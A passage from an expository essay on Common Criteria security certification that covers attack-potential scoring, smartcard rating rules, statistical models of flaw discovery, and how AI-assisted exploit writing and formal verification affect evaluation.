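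Some vendors responded by having the PC's signing software certified too, such as S-TRUST Sign-it. This extends the evaluation to that software and catches mistakes in it. But even correct software can't protect its user if an intruder controls the operating system, because the intruder can change what appears on the screen or what reaches the card. To close this gap, an evaluation would have to cover the operating system and everything else that runs on the PC, or the card would need a tamper-resistant reader with its own display.

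The exclusion matters more here than it did for Windows because the card's owner bears the loss. The law treated the signature as the owner's own. An owner who said that a malicious program had made it might have no evidence, since the signature would be mathematically valid and the card would be certified.

### Whether buyers could use the information

ISO/IEC answers all of these cases in the standard's introduction, which states that the fact of an evaluation "has meaning only in the context" of the properties that evaluators examined and the methods they used. Unsuitable methods, irrelevant properties or inappropriate products can produce meaningless results, so buyers should consider whether the evaluated product suits their own situation. Under Part 1 of the 2022 edition, they should compare the security problem in the security target with their own, make sure that their site meets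 the stated conditions, and follow the vendor's guidance when they install and run the product. If they fail on any of these, they cannot rely on the assurance.

This answer is logically sound. Each certificate was accurate within its scope, and a customer who connected Windows 2000 to the internet had gone outside that scope. The Windows customer could also have found this out, because the official report and the profile were both short and public. Shapiro did his analysis by reading the profile, and any specialist could have repeated it.

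Most buyers are not specialists, though. Part 1 gives this as a reason for evaluations, explaining that many owners of valuable information lack the knowledge, expertise or resources to judge whether security controls are sufficient and correct. But someone who cannot judge a firewall will usually struggle to judge whether its list of threats is complete, or whether an assumption about "a single management domain" rules out the way their own office works. These checks require much of the expertise that the certificate was supposed to replace. A large bank or a defence ministry can hire people to do them, but a town council probably chooses a product from the catalogue without doing them.

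Vendors did not encourage closer reading. Microsoft's press release on the Windows 2000 certificate (Microsoft, 2002) presented it as independent validation of the system's security features and a milestone in the company's commitment to a secure platform. But the company complained about careless reading when it helped a competitor. *The importance of Evaluated Configuration*, a Microsoft blog post, objected that buyers who worked from checklists saw Windows Server 2003 and SuSE Linux as equals because both had EAL4+, although the Windows evaluation had covered more of the tasks a server performs. The objection was reasonable, and it is good evidence that buyers were looking at the grade and not the scope.

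*Assurance and Sustainability* reports that organisations handling classified information had to use evaluated products wherever attackers could reach their systems, and that payment systems had much the same rule. A certificate satisfied the rule whether or not the evaluation's assumptions matched the site, so managers in these organisations had little reason to look further.

In at least one case, buyers could not have made the checks. *How Certification Systems Fail*, a 2012 article by Cambridge researchers in IEEE Security & Privacy, examines the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers enter their PINs. Sellers advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but an attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paper clip onto a line that carried unencrypted card details and PINs. The researchers could not determine which laboratory had done the evaluation, and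 when they asked for the certification report, which should have been public, they were refused a copy.

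## How evaluators rate an attack, and what happens when attacks get cheaper

In most of a Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory compares the product with the vendor's description of it. In the vulnerability analysis, the evaluators act as attackers. They look for ways to make the product violate its functional requirements, and they estimate how capable an attacker would have to be to do the same. The requirement for this analysis, AVA_VAN, has five levels, and the level the vendor chooses sets the strongest attacker the product has to resist.

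### From a public search to a penetration test

Evaluators start with public sources. Under the Common Criteria evaluation manual (2022), evaluators at the two lowest levels need to know roughly what someone would learn from a security mailing list and regular bulletins of known flaws. From level 3 upwards, they must also search conference proceedings and university theses. An evaluator at level 2 can therefore follow every rule and still miss an attack already published in a thesis or conference paper.

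From level 2 upwards, the evaluators also read the vendor's documents and list possible weaknesses in the product. The manual groups these under five headings. An attacker might bypass a protection, tamper with it, defeat it directly by guessing a secret, or learn something by watching the device work, or poor instructions might lead the owner to set the product up insecurely.

Evaluators search more thoroughly at higher levels. At level 2 they rely on their experience of similar products. At level 3 they also follow up "areas of concern", such as an interface so complicated that its programmers probably made mistakes, even if nobody can yet point to one. At levels 4 and 5 they state in advance what they will examine and how, and they cover all the design evidence.

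Evaluators then run penetration tests to check for the flaws they suspect. They have to describe each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it, though they may improvise further tests if they record them. They don't have to test for flaws that only an attacker stronger than the evaluation level assumes could exploit, unless they need the test to find out how hard the attack is.

A product fails if an attacker of the chosen strength could use a flaw in it. If only a stronger attacker could use the flaw, the evaluators report it as a "residual vulnerability" and the product passes. Evaluators may also set a flaw aside if the product's surroundings prevent anyone from using it. For example, if the vendor has assumed that the firewall will be kept in a locked room, evaluators can disregard attacks that require someone to open the case.

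| Level | How evaluators search | Attacker the product must resist | Assurance levels that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources | Basic | EAL1 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Public sources and an unstructured look at the vendor's documents | Basic | EAL2, EAL3 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | A focused search that includes some source code | Enhanced-basic | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | A methodical search, planned in advance | Moderate | EAL5 |
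| AVA_VAN.5 | A methodical search, planned in advance | High | EAL6, EAL7 |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EUCC, classes certificates at AVA_VAN level 1 or 2 as "substantial" and those at levels 3 to 5 as "high". A product can therefore be labelled "high" after an evaluation against an attacker whom the Common Criteria rate only as enhanced-basic. The label must also show the AVA_VAN number, so a buyer who knows the scale can tell how strong an attacker the evaluation assumed. The scheme normally allows levels 4 and 5 only for kinds of product, such as smartcards, for which it has agreed evaluation methods.

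### Adding up the points

Evaluators decide which attackers could use a flaw by scoring the attack on five factors and adding up the points. The total is the attack potential that the attack requires.

| Factor | Points in the 2022 manual |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; then 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five and 17 for six; 19 for anything longer |
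| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Time covers finding the possible flaw, working out an attack and carrying it out. A proficient person is familiar with how the type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying principles and how to devise new attacks. Information is restricted if the vendor shares it with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, sensitive if only certain teams at the vendor have it, and critical if only a few individuals do. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples, and moderate if it takes less than a month and fewer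 than a hundred samples. Specialised equipment takes some effort to obtain, while bespoke equipment is made to order, restricted or very expensive.

| Total | Attacker who could carry out the attack | Levels at which the product fails if the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | All five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | None |

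The manual gives the example of a terminal protected by a number code. Users choose four to six digits, with no digit repeated and no runs such as 3456. In the worst case everybody chooses four digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. The terminal permits at most 60 attempts an hour. An attacker trying codes at random would need 2,513 attempts on average, or about 42 hours, and could do it without skill, inside knowledge or special equipment. The manual gives this attack a total of 1, but its table seems to require at least 2, with one point for taking more than a day and another for easy access. The product fails at every level with either total, but a discrepancy in such a simple example suggests that difficult cases leave much room for judgement.

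According to the manual, the values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Evaluators can also choose a value between two entries. The points are a convention for ranking attacks, so an attack that scores 20 is not necessarily twice as hard as one that scores 10, or half as likely. The convention has nonetheless become more formal. The explanation of vulnerability analysis is in an informative annex of the 2022 manual, but ISO/IEC made the corresponding annex a normative part of the methodology in May 2026.

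### One flaw scored twice

Suppose a specialist spends five months finding a flaw in the certified firewall. The work requires documents that the vendor gives only to business partners, a few weeks of access to the device, and specialised test equipment. The specialist then publishes the result, and somebody else writes a program that automates most of the steps. A proficient person can now repeat the attack within a week, using public information and less than a day of access, but still needs the test equipment.

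| Factor | At discovery | After publication and automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five months: 15 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 32, beyond high | 9, basic |

At 32 points the flaw is residual, and the firewall can pass even at AVA_VAN.5. At 9 points the same unchanged firewall fails at every level, including AVA_VAN.1, for which evaluators only search public sources.

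Time accounts for 14 of the 23 lost points. If the attack became faster and nothing else changed, the total would still fall to 18, and the firewall would fail at levels 4 and 5. According to the manual, attackers can substitute one factor for another, for instance by using better tools to save time, and people create attack tools that need little skill and distribute them freely on the internet.

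Both totals are correct for their dates, and an evaluator would have been right to rate the attack at 32 in the month of its discovery. But an EUCC certificate can last up to five years, and the attack could become much easier at any point in that period. The scale also misses some changes in difficulty, because everything that takes longer than six months gets 19 points. An attack that once took ten years and now takes seven months keeps the same score.

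### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method produces one total for the whole attack, while smartcard evaluators keep two sets of points, one for finding an attack and one for repeating it on another card. The rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Banks and other card issuers wanted the distinction because they manage risk across millions of cards. They need to know how difficult an attack is for the first person who makes it work, and how difficult it is for everyone else once instructions are on the internet.

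The evaluators assume that whoever finds the attack writes complete instructions for a different person, who doesn't have to work out where on the chip to aim or which mathematics to use. ENISA calls this a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they know. The table also gives more points for slow repetition than for slow discovery. This makes sense because an attacker who needs three weeks for each card can't attack many cards. Work that takes between a week and a month scores 3 if it is part of finding the attack and 6 if every repetition takes that long.

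An expert may take two months to develop an attack, using restricted information, about twenty cards and specialised equipment. A proficient person with the same equipment can then repeat it in less than a day on a few cards.

| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
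| Subtotal | 16 | 9 |

The evaluators add the subtotals and get 25 points. Smartcards have their own thresholds: 16 points for resistance to a basic attacker, 21 for enhanced-basic, 25 for moderate and 31 for high. A card that this attack defeats can still pass at AVA_VAN.4 but not at AVA_VAN.5, the usual target for bank cards.

Once an attack technique becomes routine, the method stops awarding points for the effort of inventing it. The certification body sets the cutoff date, which is harmonised across the EUCC. If the technique in the example passes that date and a proficient person can adapt it to this card in a few days, finding the attack scores 10, the total drops to 19, and the card resists only a basic attacker. The smartcard scheme's scoring therefore accounts for the change shown in the firewall example, but the new score matters only when somebody evaluates the card again.

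Adding the subtotals loses some of the information the issuers asked for. An attack that scores 22 to find and 3 to repeat gets the same total as one that scores 12 and 13, but the first would be much more dangerous to an issuer because almost anyone can repeat it.

Two special rules cover the worst cases of repetition. If every card contains the same master key and the original attacker extracts it, evaluators normally give no points for repetition, because the instructions for repeating the attack now include the key. Evaluators also consider how long a stolen secret stays useful. An attack that takes a week is not practical if the card holds only its own keys and the issuer blocks them within days of a reported loss, but even a year-long attack may be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system.

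### What a laboratory can do in three months

ENISA expects testing at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months for a new chip, and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip. An attack may take longer than that, so evaluators often stop once they have shown that it would work and estimate the remaining time. For example, if they have recovered part of a key, they calculate how long the rest would take. They can claim more than four months only if they support the estimate with measurements rather than intuition or a lucky success.

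Evaluators can also save time by finding weak points on special samples before they turn to the real card. The vendor may supply cards with some protections switched off, or with keys that the evaluators already know. An ordinary thief has no such samples, so the evaluators calculate one total for an attacker without them and another for the work as they did it, adding up to nine points to the second for how closely the vendor guards the samples. They normally use the lower total.

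The rating is partly negotiated. The evaluators justify each value, the vendor can challenge it, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. A vendor whose card has just missed the threshold has an incentive to argue that a microscope is bespoke rather than specialised, since that would add two points in each column. A price guide limits such arguments. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is generally standard, up to €200,000 specialised, and above that bespoke.

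### Keeping the list of attacks current

Expert groups maintain a catalogue of known kinds of attack on smartcards, and a laboratory has to consider at least those when it evaluates a card. The groups include chip makers, card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. The public version of the catalogue contains only outlines, and the certification bodies keep the detailed descriptions and examples of ratings.

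In a presentation, CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, explained that cards needed separate treatment because researchers attack them intensively, the state of the art changes extremely quickly, and powerful attacks are not necessarily costly. The revision history in Common Criteria (2013) gives some idea of how often the experts responded, with versions issued in April and December 2007, March 2009, April 2012 and May 2013. The 2009 version updated the rating categories. The 2013 version reorganised the material on side channels, through which information leaks while a device computes, and added a chapter on keeping a card's programs separate. ENISA lists the current version as applicable since December 2025.

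The experts also revise the rating guide as computing power grows, tools become cheaper and new ones appear. A high-end graphics card now counts as standard equipment. These revisions deal with adaptive adversaries better than a fixed list of tests would. They work partly because smartcards resemble one another, a few companies make most of the chips, and the same specialists meet year after year. ENISA still warns that the catalogue is not exhaustive and encourages manufacturers and laboratories to look for new attacks.

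Other industries have borrowed the method. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) uses the split between finding an attack and repeating it for software that helps people sign in to websites. But the method often fits other products poorly, as O'Donoghue (2026) explains in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation to an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and the protected areas of phones. The smartcard method concentrates on physical attacks, and its points for the number of samples an attacker destroys mean little when the attack is remote. Phones usually have individual keys, so the loss of one phone's keys is much less serious than a remote attack that works on every phone. Vendors also patch phones regularly, which is difficult or impossible with many cards.

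O'Donoghue's group is working on a scale for software that would distinguish attackers by how well they know the target and how much time they have. The group is still deciding whether to give points for conditions such as needing the victim to open a file. Those conditions affect how likely an attack is to succeed as well as how hard it is to build, and the existing scales don't score likelihood separately.

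### What the score leaves out

The manual's procedure for judging resistance begins with a list of attack scenarios. Evaluators calculate the points for each, test those they are unsure about, and compare the successful ones with the threshold. The verdict therefore depends on the lowest-scoring successful attack on the list. Call its score *S*, and let *T* be the lowest score among all possible successful attacks, including those nobody has thought of. *T* can't be higher than *S*. Further searching can lower *S* towards *T* but can't raise it.

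Evaluators can score only the attacks that someone has thought of. If they find no working attack, the product passes at the level the vendor chose, and the certificate looks the same whether *T* is 40 or 4. The quality of the search then matters more than the arithmetic. If a good laboratory with an up-to-date catalogue finds nothing, there is some reason to believe that *T* is not very low, since the laboratory has tried the obvious attacks and many that are not obvious. But nobody can calculate from the score how strong that reason is.

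The score also captures little about how vulnerabilities combine. According to the manual, several vulnerabilities that each seem hard to exploit may deserve a lower rating together, because one can make another easier to exploit. The manual gives no formula for this, so the evaluator has to judge. O'Donoghue likewise lists multi-part attacks among the things the smartcard method does not really consider.

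Evaluators assign no points for motivation either, although the manual defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. The manual reasonably explains that, except at the extremes, evaluators can't derive the probability of an attack from an attacker's motivation, and that the value of what the product protects depends on who owns it. Whoever writes a protection profile may take motivation into account if they know where customers will use the product. Otherwise a firewall gets the same score in a village library as in a central bank, even though far more people will spend five months attacking the bank's.

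### How AI changes the inputs

The scoring tables describe human attackers. They measure elapsed time rather than hours of labour, so a group that divides the work and finishes in a week scores 1 point for time, however many people took part. The general manual also gives a team of proficient people 3 points for expertise, the same as one proficient person. Money affects the score only through equipment. These simplifications did little harm while skilled people were scarce, because an attacker who needed fifty of them would have had trouble hiring them. AI agents that work in parallel make an attack on that scale much more plausible, and the tables would give hardly any points for the size of the team.

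AI also blurs the distinction between grades of expertise. The smartcard rules rate people as proficient if they follow ready-made procedures, and as experts if they can devise new attacks, adapt complex ones or operate the most complicated equipment. If a model can adapt complex attacks, a proficient person who uses it can do work that used to need an expert.

It isn't clear how an evaluator should rate a layman who directs such a model. By the definitions, the layman scores 0 for expertise. If the evaluator treats the model as an expert member of the team, the attack scores 6 for expertise on the general scale. If the model counts as equipment, it is probably standard, because anyone can rent it, and also scores 0. The six-point difference is enough to move an attack from high to moderate, or from moderate to basic. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a new topic for the software scale, under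 the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an attack.

Repeating an attack may also take less effort. In the firewall example, a proficient person could carry out the attack in a week only after somebody had written a program, and a model that can write such programs would make that possible sooner. When known attacks become easier, a product that already resists them stays almost as secure, but one that passed with residual vulnerabilities may become much less secure.

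Laboratories can use the same models, so they should now be able to test more in three person-months. This will help products that haven't been evaluated yet, but it will help those already certified only if somebody pays the laboratory to test them again.

Standards bodies are also applying the scoring method to attacks on AI. The *Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group responsible for the Common Criteria standards, lists a project on rating attacks against products that use deep learning.

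The Common Criteria manual excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from vulnerability analysis, so discovering one would not change a product's score. Evaluators check whether the firewall implements its encryption correctly and assume that the algorithm itself is strong. This was a sensible division of labour, because a product laboratory is poorly placed to judge mathematics that specialists have studied for decades, and national schemes may issue their own rules on which algorithms are acceptable. But if somebody, with or without AI, finds a serious weakness in an algorithm that the firewall uses, an attacker who learns of it might be able to read traffic that the certificate covers. The certification body would have to respond through its cryptographic rules, and it can't do that until it knows which algorithm is weak.

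## Why testing finds too few of the flaws an attacker could use

When a laboratory finds no working attack, the product may be sound, or it may have flaws that take longer to find than the evaluation lasts. Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* gives a simple statistical model in which even a defender with 10,000 times the attacker's resources doesn't know about most of the flaws the attacker finds.

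### A million flaws

Suppose a program has *N* independent flaws, and a tester needs *m* hours on average to find any particular one. The chance that *t* hours of testing will reveal a given flaw is 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*), so the tester should find about *N*(1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)) flaws.

Anderson imagines an operating system like Windows with 1 million flaws, each of which takes 1 billion hours to find. The attacker works for the Iranian Revolutionary Guard and has half a dozen people, who can do 10,000 hours of testing a year. The defender works for the NSA and has the source code, dozens of PhDs, oversight of the commercial evaluation laboratories and reports from allied governments. Together, these resources provide 100 million hours of testing a year, the working time of about 50,000 people.

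After a year the attacker has found 10 flaws and the defender has found about 95,000, which Anderson rounds to 100,000. That is less than a tenth of the total, so the defender has roughly a 10% chance of knowing about any one of the attacker's flaws and less than a one in ten billion chance of knowing about all ten. To have an even chance of finding all ten, the defender would need 2.7 billion hours, or 27 years at the same rate. Even if the vendor fixes all 95,000 flaws, a new attacker with the same budget will find nine flaws instead of ten.

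Anderson made up these figures to illustrate the argument. In the 2008 version, in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, the attacker has 1,000 hours a year and the defender has 10,000,000. The attacker finds one flaw, and the defender has a 1% chance of knowing about it. Anderson added that a defender with ten times as many hours would find that flaw after ten years, by which time the attacker would have found nine more. This slightly overstates the defender's chances, since the formula gives only a 63% chance of finding the flaw in ten years.

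### Reliability growth

Software becomes more reliable as people test and repair it, which engineers call reliability growth. If a program has only one flaw, the chance that the flaw survives *t* hours of testing is e^(−*Et*), where *E* is the rate at which testing triggers it (1/*m* in the example above). This chance falls quickly. A flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find on average has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 hours of testing, but less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000.

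Large programs improve much more slowly. The chance that the next test will fail falls only as *k*/*t*, where the constant *k* depends on the quality of the original code and the scope of the testing. Researchers first noticed this in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and many later studies confirmed it. Engineers who build safety-critical systems have a rule that achieving a million hours between failures requires at least a million hours of testing. Critics of President Reagan's missile defence programme used this argument, because nobody could test such a system fully before it was needed.

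Improvement slows because some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. Testing soon removes the easy ones, and each further hour is less likely to reveal one of the rest. A flaw that causes failures at a rate *E* per hour has a chance e^(−*Et*) of remaining after *t* hours of testing, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is *E* × e^(−*Et*). The derivative with respect to *E*, (1 − *Et*)e^(−*Et*), is zero when *E* = 1/*t*, where the contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(e·*t*), or about 0.37/*t*. At any point, the flaws that contribute most are therefore those that take about as long to find as the testing has lasted. Testers have probably already found any flaw that is much easier to trigger, and a much harder one rarely causes a failure.

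A single flaw's maximum contribution therefore falls as 1/*t*, and a program with many flaws of widely varying difficulty follows the same pattern, *k*/*t*. Brady, Anderson and Ball proved this result under fairly general assumptions in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999).

The maximum also limits what a fixed amount of testing can guarantee. If a laboratory tests for *t* hours and the vendor repairs everything it finds, an attacker who then works for *s* hours can expect to find at most *N* × *s*/(e·*t*) of the remaining flaws. In Anderson's example this limit is 37, compared with the nine that the attacker finds. The limit is useful only if the tester has far more time than the attacker. A laboratory might spend three person-months, or about 500 hours, testing a new smartcard chip. If attackers around the world work on the same chip for a total of 5,000 hours, the limit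 is 3.7 times the number of flaws in it, so it guarantees nothing.

Testing is also a poor guide to how a program will behave in conditions that the testers didn't reproduce. Anderson compares this to snakes hunting rabbits. The snakes catch the less alert rabbits but leave plenty of slow ones, which are in trouble if foxes arrive. In the same way, years of ordinary use can remove the flaws that ordinary users run into but leave many that only an attacker would look for.

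### Unequal and related flaws

Some real flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the average time needed to find each of Anderson's million flaws varies from one hour to a trillion hours, with as many flaws between one and ten hours as between ten and a hundred, and so on. The defender now does better than in Anderson's version, finding all the easy flaws and most of the flaws that the attacker finds. But the attacker also finds, on average, between three and four flaws that the defender has missed, so the defender still loses.

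Flaws are not independent. Anderson points out that if 90% of a program's vulnerabilities are of one kind and the vendor can block that kind, the model should treat them as a single vulnerability. The dependence can also help an attacker, who may find dozens of related flaws by inventing one new technique.

Testers can estimate how many flaws remain by planting some of their own. If they plant 100 and a colleague finds 70 of them plus 70 genuine ones, there are probably about 30 genuine flaws left. They can also compare two independent searches. If one person finds 30 flaws and another finds 20, with three in common, the second person found a tenth of the first person's flaws. The second person's 20 are therefore probably about a tenth of the total, which would be 200. Anderson warns that the real number is almost always higher, because these estimates assume that the unknown flaws are like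 the known ones.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The best data on how often real searchers find the same flaws come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation. It uses records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a private group the study calls BUSBY. A zero-day vulnerability is one with no publicly released fix, and an exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to attack. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of the vulnerabilities other people had found and disclosed.

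Outsiders typically found and disclosed 0.9% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stock over 90 days and 5.8% over a year. Over the whole 14 years, they found and disclosed 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months. Ablon and Bogart found no type of vulnerability, platform or source code that clearly predicted a long life, but they had too few disclosed cases to rule out such a pattern.

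The annual figure is not far from Anderson's 10%. It shows that one skilled group can hold many flaws for years without anyone else reporting them, but it doesn't confirm the model, since Anderson invented the budgets that produced the 10%. Ablon and Bogart suggest that flaws may be very numerous or very hard to find. The private group may also have used different methods from people who publish, since automated testing and manual analysis often find different flaws.

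The study could not count people who found the same flaws and kept quiet, so the true overlap may be higher. In conference slides also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon noted that the study compared private data with public data, and that several private collections would have been better. There was little other research to compare the study with. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2017 conference panel by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, described public research on zero-days as sparse.

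When different people rarely find the same flaws, governments also have a reason not to report the ones they find. The United States has a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, this process would rarely favour disclosure, even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Anderson's NSA defender might therefore find a flaw and not report it, leaving everyone exposed.

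### When both sides use AI

AI lets attackers and defenders do far more testing. The model gives a rough idea of what happens if both sides' testing hours increase by the same factor. The table shows the number of flaws that the defender has missed and the attacker finds in a year.

| Testing by each side | All flaws equally hard to find | Difficulty spread from one hour to a trillion |
|---|---|---|
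| As in Anderson's example | 9 | 3.6 |
| 10 times as much | 37 | 3.6 |
| 100 times as much | 0.05 | 3.6 |

If all flaws are equally hard to find, more testing by both sides helps the attacker at first. But at 100 times the original effort, the defender has found all but about 45 of the million flaws, leaving the attacker almost none. If difficulty varies widely, both sides move on to rarer flaws, and the attacker does as well as before. The second case is closer to the *k*/*t* pattern that IBM and others observed. It suggests that AI will help defenders only if their testing grows faster than the attackers' does, or if they use AI for something other than testing.

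If attackers and defenders use the same tools, defenders could benefit more than the table suggests. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the two sides search independently, but two people who run the same AI model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. A vendor can run the AI model before releasing the product and fix the flaws it finds before attackers can use them.

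AI also speeds up turning a discovered vulnerability into a working exploit, which took people a median of 22 days in Ablon and Bogart's data. The AI company Anthropic gave two of its models vulnerabilities from the Firefox browser. The older model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Firefox's developers had already fixed these flaws, so the result mainly matters to people who haven't installed the fixes.

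Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. Anderson predicted that the NSA would report so many flaws that Microsoft would find an excuse to stop fixing them. In the middle row of the table, the defender finds about 630,000 flaws if all are equally hard to find. Anthropic reports flaws that its models find in open-source software. It notes that the volunteers and companies who maintain this software are receiving more security reports, and it considers their existing workload when it contacts them.

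Automated testers usually look for crashes, so they tend to miss flaws that don't cause one, such as a program letting the wrong person read a file. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. The paper compares four ways of using language models to find them. The simplest worked best, and attackers can use simple methods too.

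### Smaller programs and fewer kinds of flaw

Anderson's solution to this statistical problem is to keep the system simple. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates that programmers leave between 3 and 20 bugs in every 1,000 lines, and that a thorough review cuts the number by a factor of 10 to 100. At 20 per 1,000, a program needs 50 million lines to contain a million bugs. A 10,000-line program would contain between 30 and 200 before review, and perhaps only a few afterwards. Not every bug is a security flaw, so a careful team has some hope of finding all the ones that are. Anderson therefore recommends putting a small, simple device, such as a mail guard, between a secret network and the outside world, instead of trusting a large commercial product.

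Vendors can also block a whole class of flaw without finding each example. A stack overflow occurs when a program writes more data than it has set aside space for and overwrites neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker take control. Compilers can add a known value, called a "canary", next to the space, along with code that stops the program if the value changes. Operating systems can also load programs at unpredictable memory addresses, so that the attacker doesn't know which addresses to target. If such measures blocked 900,000 of Anderson's million flaws, the attacker would find one a year instead of ten, whereas the defender's 100,000,000 hours of testing only reduced the ten to nine.

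These defences are imperfect. Anderson says it took years to "sort-of-not-quite fix" stack overflows, and new kinds of flaw keep appearing.

### The falling cost of proof

Formal verification avoids sampling. Engineers specify what the program must do, then construct a mathematical proof that it always does so. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that such a proof covers even the strange cases nobody thought to test.

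Formal proof has taken too much labor to be practical for a whole commercial operating system. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code, and 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of code. The proof connected the specification to the actual program, whereas proofs in the Orange Book's top class had stopped at the design.

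In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the proofs. The researchers started with existing fuzzing tests, short programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that cause a crash. They turned these tests into specifications, and Claude had to prove that no input would make the test program crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own checks.

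EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs, for every input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents.

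These proofs are not directly comparable with seL4's, because most of the library proofs show only that the code doesn't fail in certain ways, while seL4's show that the kernel does what its specification requires. A closer comparison is xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify its 6,657-line kernel in 102 days, including the time spent building their proof framework. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is less than seven person-months, which is more than 25 times faster per line of code than seL4.

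The agents' proof is also far longer, at 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for every line of the kernel. The length matters less than it would have for seL4, because the agents write the proof and a program checks it. The researchers still had to design the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

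### What the proofs assume

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the computer, so the model has to match the real machine. The library proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is simpler to model than the x86 design in most PCs and servers. They don't cover the x86 version of the same library, because the compiler produces different instructions for it. Proofs are starting to cover x86 code too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Proofs about compiled code don't require anyone to trust the compiler.

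Models and supporting software can contain mistakes too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and fixed a bug in the official RISC-V model that their proof relied on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a data compression library, and found a memory overflow. The flaw was in the runtime of Lean, the proof language. The program needed this runtime to run, but the proof didn't cover it.

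Some proofs also contain assumptions that a casual reader would miss. In Lean, an author can declare a statement to be an axiom, and the checker will accept it without proof. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a set of Lean proofs for SP1, a system that produces evidence that a computation was done correctly, and listed what was proved and what was assumed, including the consistency of the system's memory. An evaluator would have to identify a proof's assumptions in this way before relying on it, much as a careful buyer reads the assumptions in a security target.

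Even a flawless proof covers only the property in its specification. The xv6 proof shows that one program can't corrupt the kernel, but not that one program can't learn another's secrets. A proof that the IBM 4758 never crashes would not have stopped Bond and Clayton from extracting its keys, because their attack used only valid commands and caused no crash. To rule out the attack, someone would have had to specify and prove that no sequence of commands could reveal a key.

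Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the bottleneck. They work for a verification company, which sells that skill, but the examples support their argument. "Does not crash" is easy to specify for almost any library, and engineers can reuse it 239 times. The rules for a bank's key-handling program apply only to that program and take expert knowledge to write. No one has a precise specification for most of what people want from an AI model.

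## Who pays for the evaluation and who relies on it

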